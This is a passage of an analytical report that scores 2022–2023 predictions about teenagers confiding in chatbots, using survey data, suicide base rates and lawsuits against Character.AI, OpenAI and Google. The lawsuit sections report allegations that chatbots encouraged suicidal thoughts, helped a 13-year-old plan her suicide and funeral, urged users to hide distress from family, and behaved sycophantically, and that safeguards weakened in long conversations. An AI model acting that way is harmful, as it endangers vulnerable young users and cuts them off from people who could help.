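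The case passes the test of expert judgement less clearly. La Libre reported that a psychiatrist whom Pierre saw from time to time shared Claire's belief that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) quotes Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, who thought that an extremely strong emotional dependence had led to the suicide. The psychiatrist's opinion should count for more because the psychiatrist had met Pierre, but the public learned of it second-hand. Pierre had also been in trouble before he found Eliza. A year earlier, Claire had pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. Marcus wrote in April 2023 that causality was "murky" and that the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible.

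Marcus predicted that a death would be publicly tied to a chatbot, and Pierre's was, so it is fair to count the forecast as a hit. Whether the chatbot caused the death remains unproven, because the case has produced no known formal finding. Pierre was also an adult, so his death is not evidence about teenagers.

Labels can easily overstate the evidence. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), a database entry partly written by AI, classifies the death as harm that "directly resulted" from the chatbot. That wording suits a formal finding, but the case reached expert judgement at best. The entry also describes the chatbot as based on ChatGPT in one place and on GPT-J, a separate open-source model, in another. Forecasting sites try to prevent mismatched labels. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes checking whether the headline makes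 a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria beneath it.

Chai's reaction is also a small test of Melugin's prediction. William Beauchamp, a Chai co-founder, told Vice that the company had "worked around the clock" to show a helpful message whenever a conversation turned dangerous. When Vice's reporters tried the app after the change, they could still get very harmful replies by asking for them. Melugin's prediction counts as correct here if the company only had to respond, but not if the response had to work.

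### Dates and numbers

Claire would not tell La Libre exactly when her husband died. It had happened only a few weeks earlier, so 2023 is very likely, but scoring by the date of the first public report removes the remaining doubt. But reports come late. The reporting lag between a harm and its first public report was a few weeks here and can be years if a family first speaks through a lawsuit. If Pierre had died in December, Marcus might have been right about the event but wrong about the year.

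If a claim has no date, the scorer has to choose a deadline, which should be the same for hopeful and gloomy claims. A deadline of December 2026 gives a prediction from spring 2023 about three and a half years to come true. If the event hasn't happened by then, "not yet" is a fairer verdict than "false".

Where a forecaster gave a probability, the usual mark is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

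Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If Leventov's 75% claim could be resolved, it would score (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if true and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 if false. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that did worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. On Manifold's question about AI therapists and coaches, Scott Alexander reportedly gave a probability of 5% and the traders 84%. If the answer turns out to be yes, Alexander will score 0.9025 and the traders 0.0256. If it is no, he will score 0.0025 and they will score 0.7056. Comparing these scores assumes that both had the same question in mind, which is doubtful.

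Marcus gave no number, so any score for him depends on how one reads his prose. His forecast scores between 0.04 and 0.01 if it is read as a confident prediction, at 80 to 90%, and 0.25 if it is read as an even bet. Whether the forecast is graded true or false matters even more. A scorer who insisted on the verb "caused", and treated unproven as false, would give the confident version between 0.64 and 0.81. That would be a mistake, because an unproven claim may still be true.

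Even a properly resolved score of 0.01 is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and a single event can't show that. Testing calibration takes dozens of forecasts from the same person, and hardly anyone who wrote about teenagers and chatbots in 2023 published more than one or two.

### How many deaths coincidence would produce

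Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on them. Interpreting a death linked to a chatbot therefore requires the base rate, which is how often suicide would occur in the same group without any effect from chatbots.

Survey figures from SAMHSA, the American government's agency for mental health and substance use, imply that about 25 million Americans are aged 12 to 17. If 12% of them confide in chatbots, the share that a later survey found, that makes 3 million teenagers. Briefly's *Youth suicide rates decline risks remain* summarises an analysis of official data that put the suicide rate for Americans aged 10 to 24 at 9.7 per 100,000 in 2024. At that rate, about 290 of the 3 million would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect.

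This figure is too high because the age range includes young adults. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives 2024 rates of 2.3 per 100,000 for ages 10 to 14, 9.4 for ages 15 to 19 and 17.0 for ages 20 to 24. People aged 20 to 24 accounted for about six in ten of the deaths. *Suicide Deaths* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, puts the adolescent rate at 5.7 per 100,000, which lowers the estimate to about 170 deaths a year. Taking 12% of Panchal's count of 1,478 adolescent suicides in 2024 gives a similar estimate of about 177.

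The estimate still assumes that teenagers who confide in chatbots were at average risk to begin with. Their risk may well have been higher, since people usually look for support because something is wrong. If it was twice the average, the expected number of deaths would be around 350. No one has measured their risk well enough to settle on a figure, but even the lower estimate comes to more than three deaths a week.

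So once chatbot use was this widespread, some linked death was close to certain. Not every such death becomes public. Pierre's did because Claire's father happened to see an AI expert on television and wrote to the expert. Suppose that only one family in fifty finds the conversations and tells a reporter or a lawyer. With 177 deaths a year, the chance of at least one linked death within twelve months is 1 − 0.98¹⁷⁷, or about 97%, even if every chatbot is harmless.

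Similar arithmetic makes Marcus's correct prediction somewhat less impressive. Chai's founders told Vice that the app had 5 million users. At the overall American suicide rate of 14.4 per 100,000, about 720 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year. This is a rough estimate, because many of those users lived outside the United States or had opened the app only once. Marcus still deserves credit for some foresight, because he expected before ChatGPT existed that so many people would soon be talking to chatbots and that newspapers would notice.

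A count of cases can't show cause either. Ten or a hundred deaths linked to chatbots would be compatible with chatbots raising, lowering or not changing the total number of deaths, because the count leaves out teenagers who felt better after a conversation. An effect might not show up in national totals. If confiding in chatbots raised the risk of suicide by a tenth, it would add about 18 deaths a year among the 3 million, while the American total for adolescents fell by 77 between 2023 and 2024. To detect an effect of that size, researchers would have to compare teenagers who confide in chatbots with otherwise similar teenagers who don't.

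Coincidence can explain a death that follows weeks of conversation with a chatbot, but not what the chatbot wrote. If the record shows that it repeatedly agreed with a desperate person, that is evidence about the product even if the person would have died anyway. This is the main reason to keep the grades separate instead of adding up all the cases.

### Hindsight and moving goalposts

After an event, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and they often misremember their own earlier doubts. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It could easily make Marcus's prediction seem obvious now, or make a vague worry from 2023 seem like a precise forecast of whatever came later.

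One defence against hindsight bias is to imagine the opposite result. If 2023 had passed without a linked death, commentators could have explained that just as easily by pointing out that companies add helpline messages and that few people take an app's opinions seriously. If either result would have seemed obvious afterwards, the actual one wasn't obvious beforehand. It also helps to use only text with a reliable date, and to have someone who doesn't know the outcome turn words such as "likely" into numbers. If that person can't be found, as may happen with famous cases, it is better to publish a range, such as the 80 to 90% for Marcus.

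People can loosen or tighten the standard for a correct prediction after the fact. In his later article, Marcus describes his old prediction as one of the first "chatbot-related death", a phrase that could mean anything from chatbot use to proven cause. A sceptic can instead insist, after a linked death, that only a court's verdict counts, knowing that courts take years and most cases settle. Scorers can avoid both problems by fixing the grade before looking at the cases, reporting the result at every grade, and treating any rewording as a new forecast with its own date.

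Marcus also predicted perhaps hundreds or thousands more such incidents, and scoring that prediction requires defining "incident". If any suicide by someone who had confided in a chatbot counts, the base rate alone would produce hundreds among American teenagers within a few years. If an incident counts only when a court holds a chatbot company liable, there had been none as of October 2026.

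## Whether teenagers came to confide in chatbots

Most of the predictions from 2022 and 2023 matter only if teenagers confide in chatbots. By 2026 millions had done so, but they were still a minority of teenagers. Published figures for what sounds like the same behaviour range from 12% to 72%, so an exact number is hard to give.

### The main surveys

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, which ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. The researchers gave the users a list of purposes and asked, "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" As a share of all teenagers, 57% had searched for information, 54% had got help with schoolwork, 16% had chatted casually and 12% had got "emotional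 support or advice". From sampling error alone, the last figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 14%.

In February and March 2025, a team led from the research institute RAND asked 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had turned to generative AI for "advice or help" when they felt sad, angry or nervous (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*). Overall, 13.1% said they had. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, which implies that it was only about 8% among minors.

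The team asked again in November 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reported a figure of 19.2% from 1,009 people, which implies about 16% of minors. The share of minors appears to have doubled in nine months, but the researchers had also changed the wording slightly, apparently adding stress to the list of moods, and had recruited from one survey panel instead of two. The share of all respondents who asked for such advice at least once a month barely changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second. So the growth came from people who asked less than once a month, or from the new wording.

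The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media, which had reviewed My AI. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used an "AI companion" at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

The newest American survey, also from Common Sense Media, is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed. The age breakdown implies that the share was nearly 40% among all those aged 13 to 17.

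Another frequently quoted American figure comes from the Rithm Project, which studies young people's relationships. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites the project as finding that 18% of American teens use AI for personal and relational support. But according to the education news site The 74, the survey covered 2,383 people aged 13 to 24, so the 18% may include adults.

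Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 25% of nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had used a chatbot for this purpose in the past year. A YouGov poll for the youth charity OnSide found that around 40% of young people in England turned to AI for advice, support or company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025). Particle.news' *Two in Five English Teens Use AI Chatbots for Advice or Company* reports that only 11% of the poll's 5,035 respondents, who were aged 11 to 18, had used a chatbot for mental health support, less than half the Youth Endowment Fund's figure.

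There is less evidence from elsewhere. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) compares several countries and finds that teenagers use AI mainly for learning and research. Use for personal advice and social connection was most noticeable in Brazil.

The table gives every result as a share of everyone in the sample so that the results can be compared. The 24% and 32% were converted from shares of users.

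| Survey | Ages and date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17, autumn 2025 | Ever got emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17, spring 2025 | Uses companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | US, 12–21, early 2025 | Ever sought advice or help in a low mood | 13% |
| Rithm Project, in Hopelab | US, published March 2026 | Personal and relational support | 18% |
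| McBain and colleagues | US, 12–21, November 2025 | Ever sought mental health advice | 19% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever chose a companion over a person for a serious matter | 24% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | England and Wales, 13–17 | Mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems | 32% |
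| OnSide, in Particle.news | England, 11–18, 2025 | Advice, support or company | 39% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17, spring 2025 | Uses companions at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever used a companion | 72% |

### Why the figures run from 12% to 72%

The 12% and 72% figures both come from Robb and Mann's survey of the same teenagers over the same two weeks, so most of the gap must come from differences between the questions.

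The 72% figure depends on a broad definition of companions, which the survey described as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It named Character.AI and Replika as examples but added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. It also listed chatting about "anything on your mind" as one of the activities. A boy who had once asked ChatGPT what it thought of his football team could reasonably have answered yes. Michael Robb told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large.

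In the survey, 46% of teenagers saw AI companions as a tool or program, and only 9% saw them as a friend or best friend. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) exaggerated the result by reporting that 72% of American teenagers "use AI for companionship".

Although 72% of the teenagers had ever used a companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. These figures don't show what the conversations were about. When Robb and Mann asked, 12% of all the teenagers chose emotional or mental health support. A third of companion users (about 24% of all the teenagers) had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person, but half of that third had done so only once or twice.

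Small differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between Pew's 12% and the 32% in the 2026 survey. Pew asked about "emotional support", which sounds like something for a crisis, while the 2026 survey asked about "personal problems", which almost everyone has. The 2026 survey also let children answer "less than once a month", which may have prompted them to report rare occasions that a yes-or-no question would miss. And it asked about AI in general, including the summaries Google puts above its search results, so a girl who searched for why her best friend was ignoring her and read the summary might have counted that. Use may also have grown in the five months between the surveys.

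Some figures differ because they are percentages of different groups or cover different ages. Pew's figure is 12% of all teenagers, or 18% of those who use chatbots. Adding young adults usually raises the total. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share at 20% for ages 18 to 29. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five British people aged 18 to 24 have interacted with an AI companion and two in five have used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but these figures don't cover minors.

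The choice of respondents may have made the figures too high or too low. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 341 of the 1,060 teenagers in the companion survey came from a panel that did not use random sampling, and such panels may attract people who spend more time online. Pew sampled at random but needed parents' permission, which 449 parents did not give. Some teenagers may also not have admitted to getting emotional support from a chatbot, since 58% of the parents in the survey were not OK with their teenager doing so.

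The choice of survey can therefore determine whether a forecast counts as right or wrong. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave an 80% chance that at least a quarter of American teenagers would have confided in a chatbot by April 2026. That forecast is false under Pew's question, with a poor Brier score of 0.64, but true under the 2026 Common Sense question, with a score of 0.04. The estimate of about 177 coincidental suicides a year among teenagers who confide also used Pew's 12%, and would more than triple with the 2026 Common Sense figure.

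The surveys differ less on regular use. About 8% of the people in McBain's second survey sought mental health advice from a chatbot at least monthly, and about 11% of the children in the 2026 Common Sense survey discussed feelings or problems with AI at least weekly. A reasonable estimate is that roughly one in ten young Americans regularly confides in a chatbot. The share who have ever done so could be from one in eight to nearly two in five.

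### Who confides, and why

Older teenagers confide in chatbots more than younger children do. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 48% of AI users aged 16 and 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems, compared with 29% of those aged 9 to 12. McBain and colleagues found in November 2025 that the odds of having asked for mental health advice were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. In Pew's survey, 21% of Black teenagers had got emotional support or advice, compared with 8% of white teenagers. McBain's team found no such difference in whether people had ever asked for advice. Black users seemed to ask more often, but that result comes from only 16 Black users.

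Young people with fewer people to turn to are more likely to confide in chatbots. Among AI users in the 2026 Common Sense survey, 45% of those who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of the rest. Only 5% of all the children surveyed would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem, but 14% of those who often felt lonely would. Freeland Fisher's *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* reports that only 7% of a group the Rithm Project called "private processors" felt they always had someone to turn to. In England and Wales, 38% of teenage victims of serious violence and 44% of perpetrators had used chatbots for mental health support, according to The Independent's *Staggering number of teens using chatbots for mental health support*.

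Many people who confide in chatbots are also getting professional help. In McBain's second survey, 27.7% of people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had also asked a chatbot about it, a higher share than among other respondents. They used the chatbot in addition to care or between appointments.

Hopelab, an American youth mental health organisation, and the Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22 in the spring of 2026. Thirty interviews can't show how common each reason for confiding in a chatbot is, but they explain the reasons better than a survey can. Several interviewees didn't want to burden their friends. One said that "you don't want to trauma dump all over your friends", and another had switched to ChatGPT when the friend who usually listened was going through a break-up. A teenage girl asked a chatbot about her body because she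 didn't feel judged. One young woman had asked for help with stress at about four in the morning, when nobody else was awake.

Privacy was another reason for confiding in chatbots. One young adult felt safe because "you can just delete a ChatGPT log", which overlooks the fact that a company receives the messages. Others wanted more detailed advice than they got at home. When one boy was nervous about a football match, his father only told him to focus, while the chatbot gave him steps for calming down.

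Some interviewees recognized the drawbacks. One said that chatbots' instant replies had made them irritated with friends who took longer. A teenage girl asked why anyone with a chatbot that always agrees would "go talk to somebody who might disagree with you".

Larger surveys found similar reasons but suggest that most use is lighter. Robb and Mann asked companion users to pick up to three reasons. The most common were entertainment (30%), curiosity (28%) and advice (18%). Another 17% chose constant availability and 14% the lack of judgement, while only 6% said companions made them feel less lonely. In the OnSide poll, one in ten of those who turned to AI said they had no one else to talk to.

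Adults don't know about most of these conversations. In McBain's second survey, 63.3% of respondents who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult.

### OpenAI's estimate of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company was then reporting about 800 million weekly users, so this would be about 1.2 million people a week.

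The estimate covers all ages, with no separate figure for minors. If teenagers matched the average, every million who used ChatGPT in a week would include about 1,500 such users, but their true rate could be higher or lower. OpenAI also relied on automatic detection, which can miss veiled language or misclassify a short story or a question about a friend as a personal plan. The company cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the result a lot. Adding up the weekly figures would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in more than one week.

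The estimate shows that large numbers of people bring problems as serious as suicidal thoughts to a general-purpose assistant. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because suicidal thoughts are already common. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high school pupils had considered attempting suicide.

### How the predictions did

Confiding in chatbots became common, but only a minority of teenagers did it. The Irish Times column predicted that most teenagers would treat My AI much like a search engine, and it was right about the majority if its claim is extended to chatbots in general. Searching for information and getting help with schoolwork were the most common uses on Pew's list, and even when asked the broadest question about feelings and personal problems, most teenagers said they had never confided in a chatbot. But several million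 young people did confide, so a forecast of little use besides search would have been wrong.

Many teenagers came to talk to chatbots about private matters, but the mass move to chatbot friends that some predicted has not happened so far. Among companion users, 80% spent more time with their friends than with companions, and 6% spent less. Two-thirds of all the teenagers surveyed found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) calls companion use "mainstream teen behavior", which is true only under the survey's broad definition. British data suggest that chatbots may have a stronger social pull. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among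 vulnerable children.

Many early warnings also focused on the wrong products, My AI and Replika. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports from Pew's data that 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, only 2% said they most often used an AI from a social media company such as Snapchat. My AI remained more popular in Britain, where 31% of the children in the survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites used it.

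The Manifold question about AI therapists and coaches has a threshold of about 350,000 Americans a month in 2028. McBain's second survey implies that about 3.5 million people aged 12 to 21 were asking chatbots for mental health advice at least monthly in late 2025. If ChatGPT counts as a coach, young people alone had exceeded the threshold about tenfold.

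## Deaths, injuries and the lawsuits over them

Families have sued over the deaths of at least five minors who used chatbots. Two had used Character.AI and three had used ChatGPT. Other families have sued over injuries, including a suicide attempt. By late October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death, and none of the companies had admitted causing one.

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In a complaint, the family states what it hopes to prove, and its lawyers choose which messages to quote. Even if every quotation is accurate, the claim that the messages led to a death remains an allegation until a court rules on it.

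### The suits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and had fallen in love with it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) writes that Setzer "arguably interpreted" the character's replies as encouragement to die. The word "arguably" leaves room for the defence that other readers would not have interpreted the replies that way.

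Garcia (2025) told the Senate in September 2025 that chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" her son in his last months. She remembered him as gracious and easy to parent. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that he had been struggling with his mental health. Both accounts may be accurate, but a trial would have had to establish whether his struggles began before he started using chatbots, because a boy may turn to a chatbot because he is already unwell.

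Character.AI did not dispute these details when it asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the suit even if every allegation was true. AEI, an American think tank, quotes the company as saying that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment to dismiss" similar claims, including some over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. Google argued that it had nothing to do with the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the two companies were "entirely separate".

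Two Texas families sued together in December 2024. One family alleged that a chatbot had told their autistic 17-year-old son, whose screen time they had limited, that it could understand why some children kill their parents. The other alleged that the app had exposed their 11-year-old daughter to sexual content. Both children were alive when their families sued. The boy's mother, who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee as Jane Doe, said the defendants were "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view". If companies can move such disputes into private proceedings, some injuries will go uncounted.

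Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her parents sued on 15 September 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. They alleged that she had talked at length with companions on Character.AI and confided suicidal thoughts to one of them. Two more families, one in Colorado and one in New York, sued the company the same day. Law360 reported that the injuries alleged in the three suits included a suicide attempt.

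### The ruling in Garcia's case

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let nearly all of Garcia's suit go ahead. When a defendant asks for dismissal this early, the judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. Conway therefore decided which claims Garcia could try to prove, not whether Character.AI caused Setzer's death.

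One of those arguments was that the app was a defective product. Product liability law often lets an injured person recover money from a manufacturer without showing that it was careless. This law developed around physical goods, and courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Conway treated the app as a product so long as the defect arose from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore argue that the app was defective because it had no proper age check or reporting tool, but she could not bring a product claim over the ideas that a character expressed.

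Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that designing an app is itself a form of expression, and that nobody can explain what is wrong with the design without discussing what the app does. The objection seems too strong for a missing age check, which has little to do with any particular sentence the chatbot writes. It is more persuasive for sycophancy. A company's training choices make a chatbot agreeable, which sounds like design, but the defect shows only in the wording of its replies.

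Conway also said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She let the companies assert their users' right to receive speech, but found that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman thinks that strings of words are obviously speech and that the only sensible question is whose speech they are. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant who loses at this stage has no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The order left the free-speech question open, so it would be wrong to cite it as a ruling that the First Amendment does not cover chatbots.

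Garcia alleged that Google built the underlying model and decided in 2021 not to release it, after employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". If that is true, people inside Google expected over-trust in the same year that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind publicly listed it as a risk. Conway held that the allegation could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman replies that Google or Character.AI may have fixed the problem after 2021, which the judge could not consider at that early stage of the case.

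A warning that is too vague to score can still matter in court, as evidence that a company knew of a danger. Conway wrote that releasing the app had "created a foreseeable risk of harm". In law, a harm can be foreseeable without being likely. Someone who thought there was a 2% chance of a death could have foreseen it in this sense, even while predicting that it would not happen.

The judge dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Goldman predicted that the order would lead lawyers to bring more cases. Just over a year later, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI alone. Goldman was right that more cases would follow, but ChatGPT had so many users that lawyers would probably have filed some of these suits without the order.

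### Settlement and bankruptcy

Garcia's case never went to trial. On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed in principle to settle it, along with the Texas suit and the three from September 2025. The filings did not disclose the terms (The Washington Times, 2026) and contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the dispute. Nearly a week later, ABC 17 News reported a joint statement in which Character.AI and the families' lawyers promised to keep working together on the safety of young users. The suits were dismissed with prejudice in October 2026, so the families cannot bring the same claims again.

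The settlement is weak evidence about whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Companies settle strong claims because they expect to lose, but they also settle weak ones to avoid the expense of a trial and the release of internal documents. Knowing the size of the payment might have helped show which kind of claim this was. The settlement also ended the most advanced attempt to get an appeal court to rule on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

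Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. This procedure lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

The company's computing costs look like a bigger problem than the lawsuits. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, according to figures 404 Media, a news site, took from the chief executive's declaration. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even if nobody had sued. The failure of one company whose computing costs so far exceeded its revenue is poor evidence for the possibility Goldman raised in 2025, that plaintiffs' lawyers would "extinguish the AI industry".

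Disney agreed to pay $20 million for some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and the company said it would wind down its platform if it could not complete a sale, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against a company and makes people with claims compete with its other creditors. Families who discover old conversations after the filing may therefore have less reason to sue, and their cases may stay unknown.

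### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They alleged that over about seven months ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, given him information about suicide and discouraged him from telling his family.

OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had misused the product. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

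These two accounts overlap more than they conflict. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still write something dangerous in between. Raine's long history of suicidal thoughts means he was at higher risk than other boys his age, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made no difference. The argument about misuse depends on what a company should expect from a distressed teenager. Both sides rely on the transcripts, so they agree that the conversations took place but disagree about their effect.

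In November 2025 two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed several more suits against OpenAI. One concerned a 17-year-old American boy who had died by suicide that June after conversations with ChatGPT, and others concerned adults.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his family sued in San Francisco on 14 October. The family's lawyers allege in a press release (Tech Justice Law, 2026) that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They also say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause.

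If that is right, his case would be harder to attribute to an existing illness than Raine's. But the lack of a known history is weak evidence that a teenager was well. Most of the young people in McBain's second survey who had confided in a chatbot had told nobody, and teenagers who don't tell their families about those conversations may not tell them about an illness either.

Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued OpenAI on the same day as the Habibs and alleged that ChatGPT had caused them to suffer psychosis. A day earlier, a mother and her two children had brought a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. That suit is about young users but does not belong in a count of injuries to their mental health.

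Raine's case is still open. The San Francisco court is handling many of the California suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The suits remain separate, but one judge can deal with questions they share, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product. Habib's lawyers expect his case to be included. None of the suits has produced a finding that ChatGPT caused a death.

OpenAI probably won't be able to defend itself with Section 230, a 1996 American law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. The law protected social media companies for years, but Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots.

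### Gemini on a school laptop

In November 2026 a North Carolina family sued Google over harm to their 13-year-old daughter, identified in the complaint as Emma Doe, who survived. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) describes the suit as the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI built into Chromebooks, the laptops many schools lend to pupils. A father had already sued over Gemini in March, but his son was 36 when he died.

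The girl's lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that she did not seek out Gemini. It appeared in Google's search page in December 2025, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Her school had blocked the separate Gemini chatbot, according to Punjabi Jagran's *13 ਸਾਲਾ ਬੱਚੀ ਨੇ Gemini AI ਤੋਂ ਮੰਗੀ ਮਦਦ* (2026), but she reached the same technology through AI Mode, a feature of Google Search. The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

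Her school's software for detecting signs of self-harm did not pick up the conversations. On 17 March 2026 it flagged a document she had titled "Funeral", which she had begun on 13 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). The family's lawyer told reporters that the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. The counsellor passed it on, and the student's parents were able to intervene.

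All of this comes from one side so far. If it is accurate, a sixth person would have died if a former employee had not forwarded a message. Counts of deaths leave out near misses like this one, and there is no reason to think it was the only one.

### The states' suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, and it sought to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

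The eight October suits should not count as eight separate judgements of the evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states have the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The press coverage of 2023 had the same weakness, because half a dozen articles relied on two test accounts.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, without good grounds, that its products were safe. They cite its statements to parents and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. They also allege that ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion are ways of making users dependent, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

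A state could prove that OpenAI misled parents about safety without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. This may make the states' suits easier to win than the families' suits, but a win would be weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused harm. It would not show how many children, if any, were harmed because their parents were misled.

### How long the cases took to appear

Each reporting lag in the table ends in the month the lawsuit was filed, when the public seems to have first heard of most of these cases. If a local newspaper reported the link to a chatbot earlier, the true lag is shorter.

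| Case | Age | Chatbot | Harm | Lawsuit | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta | 13 | Character.AI | Death, November 2023 | September 2025 | 22 months |
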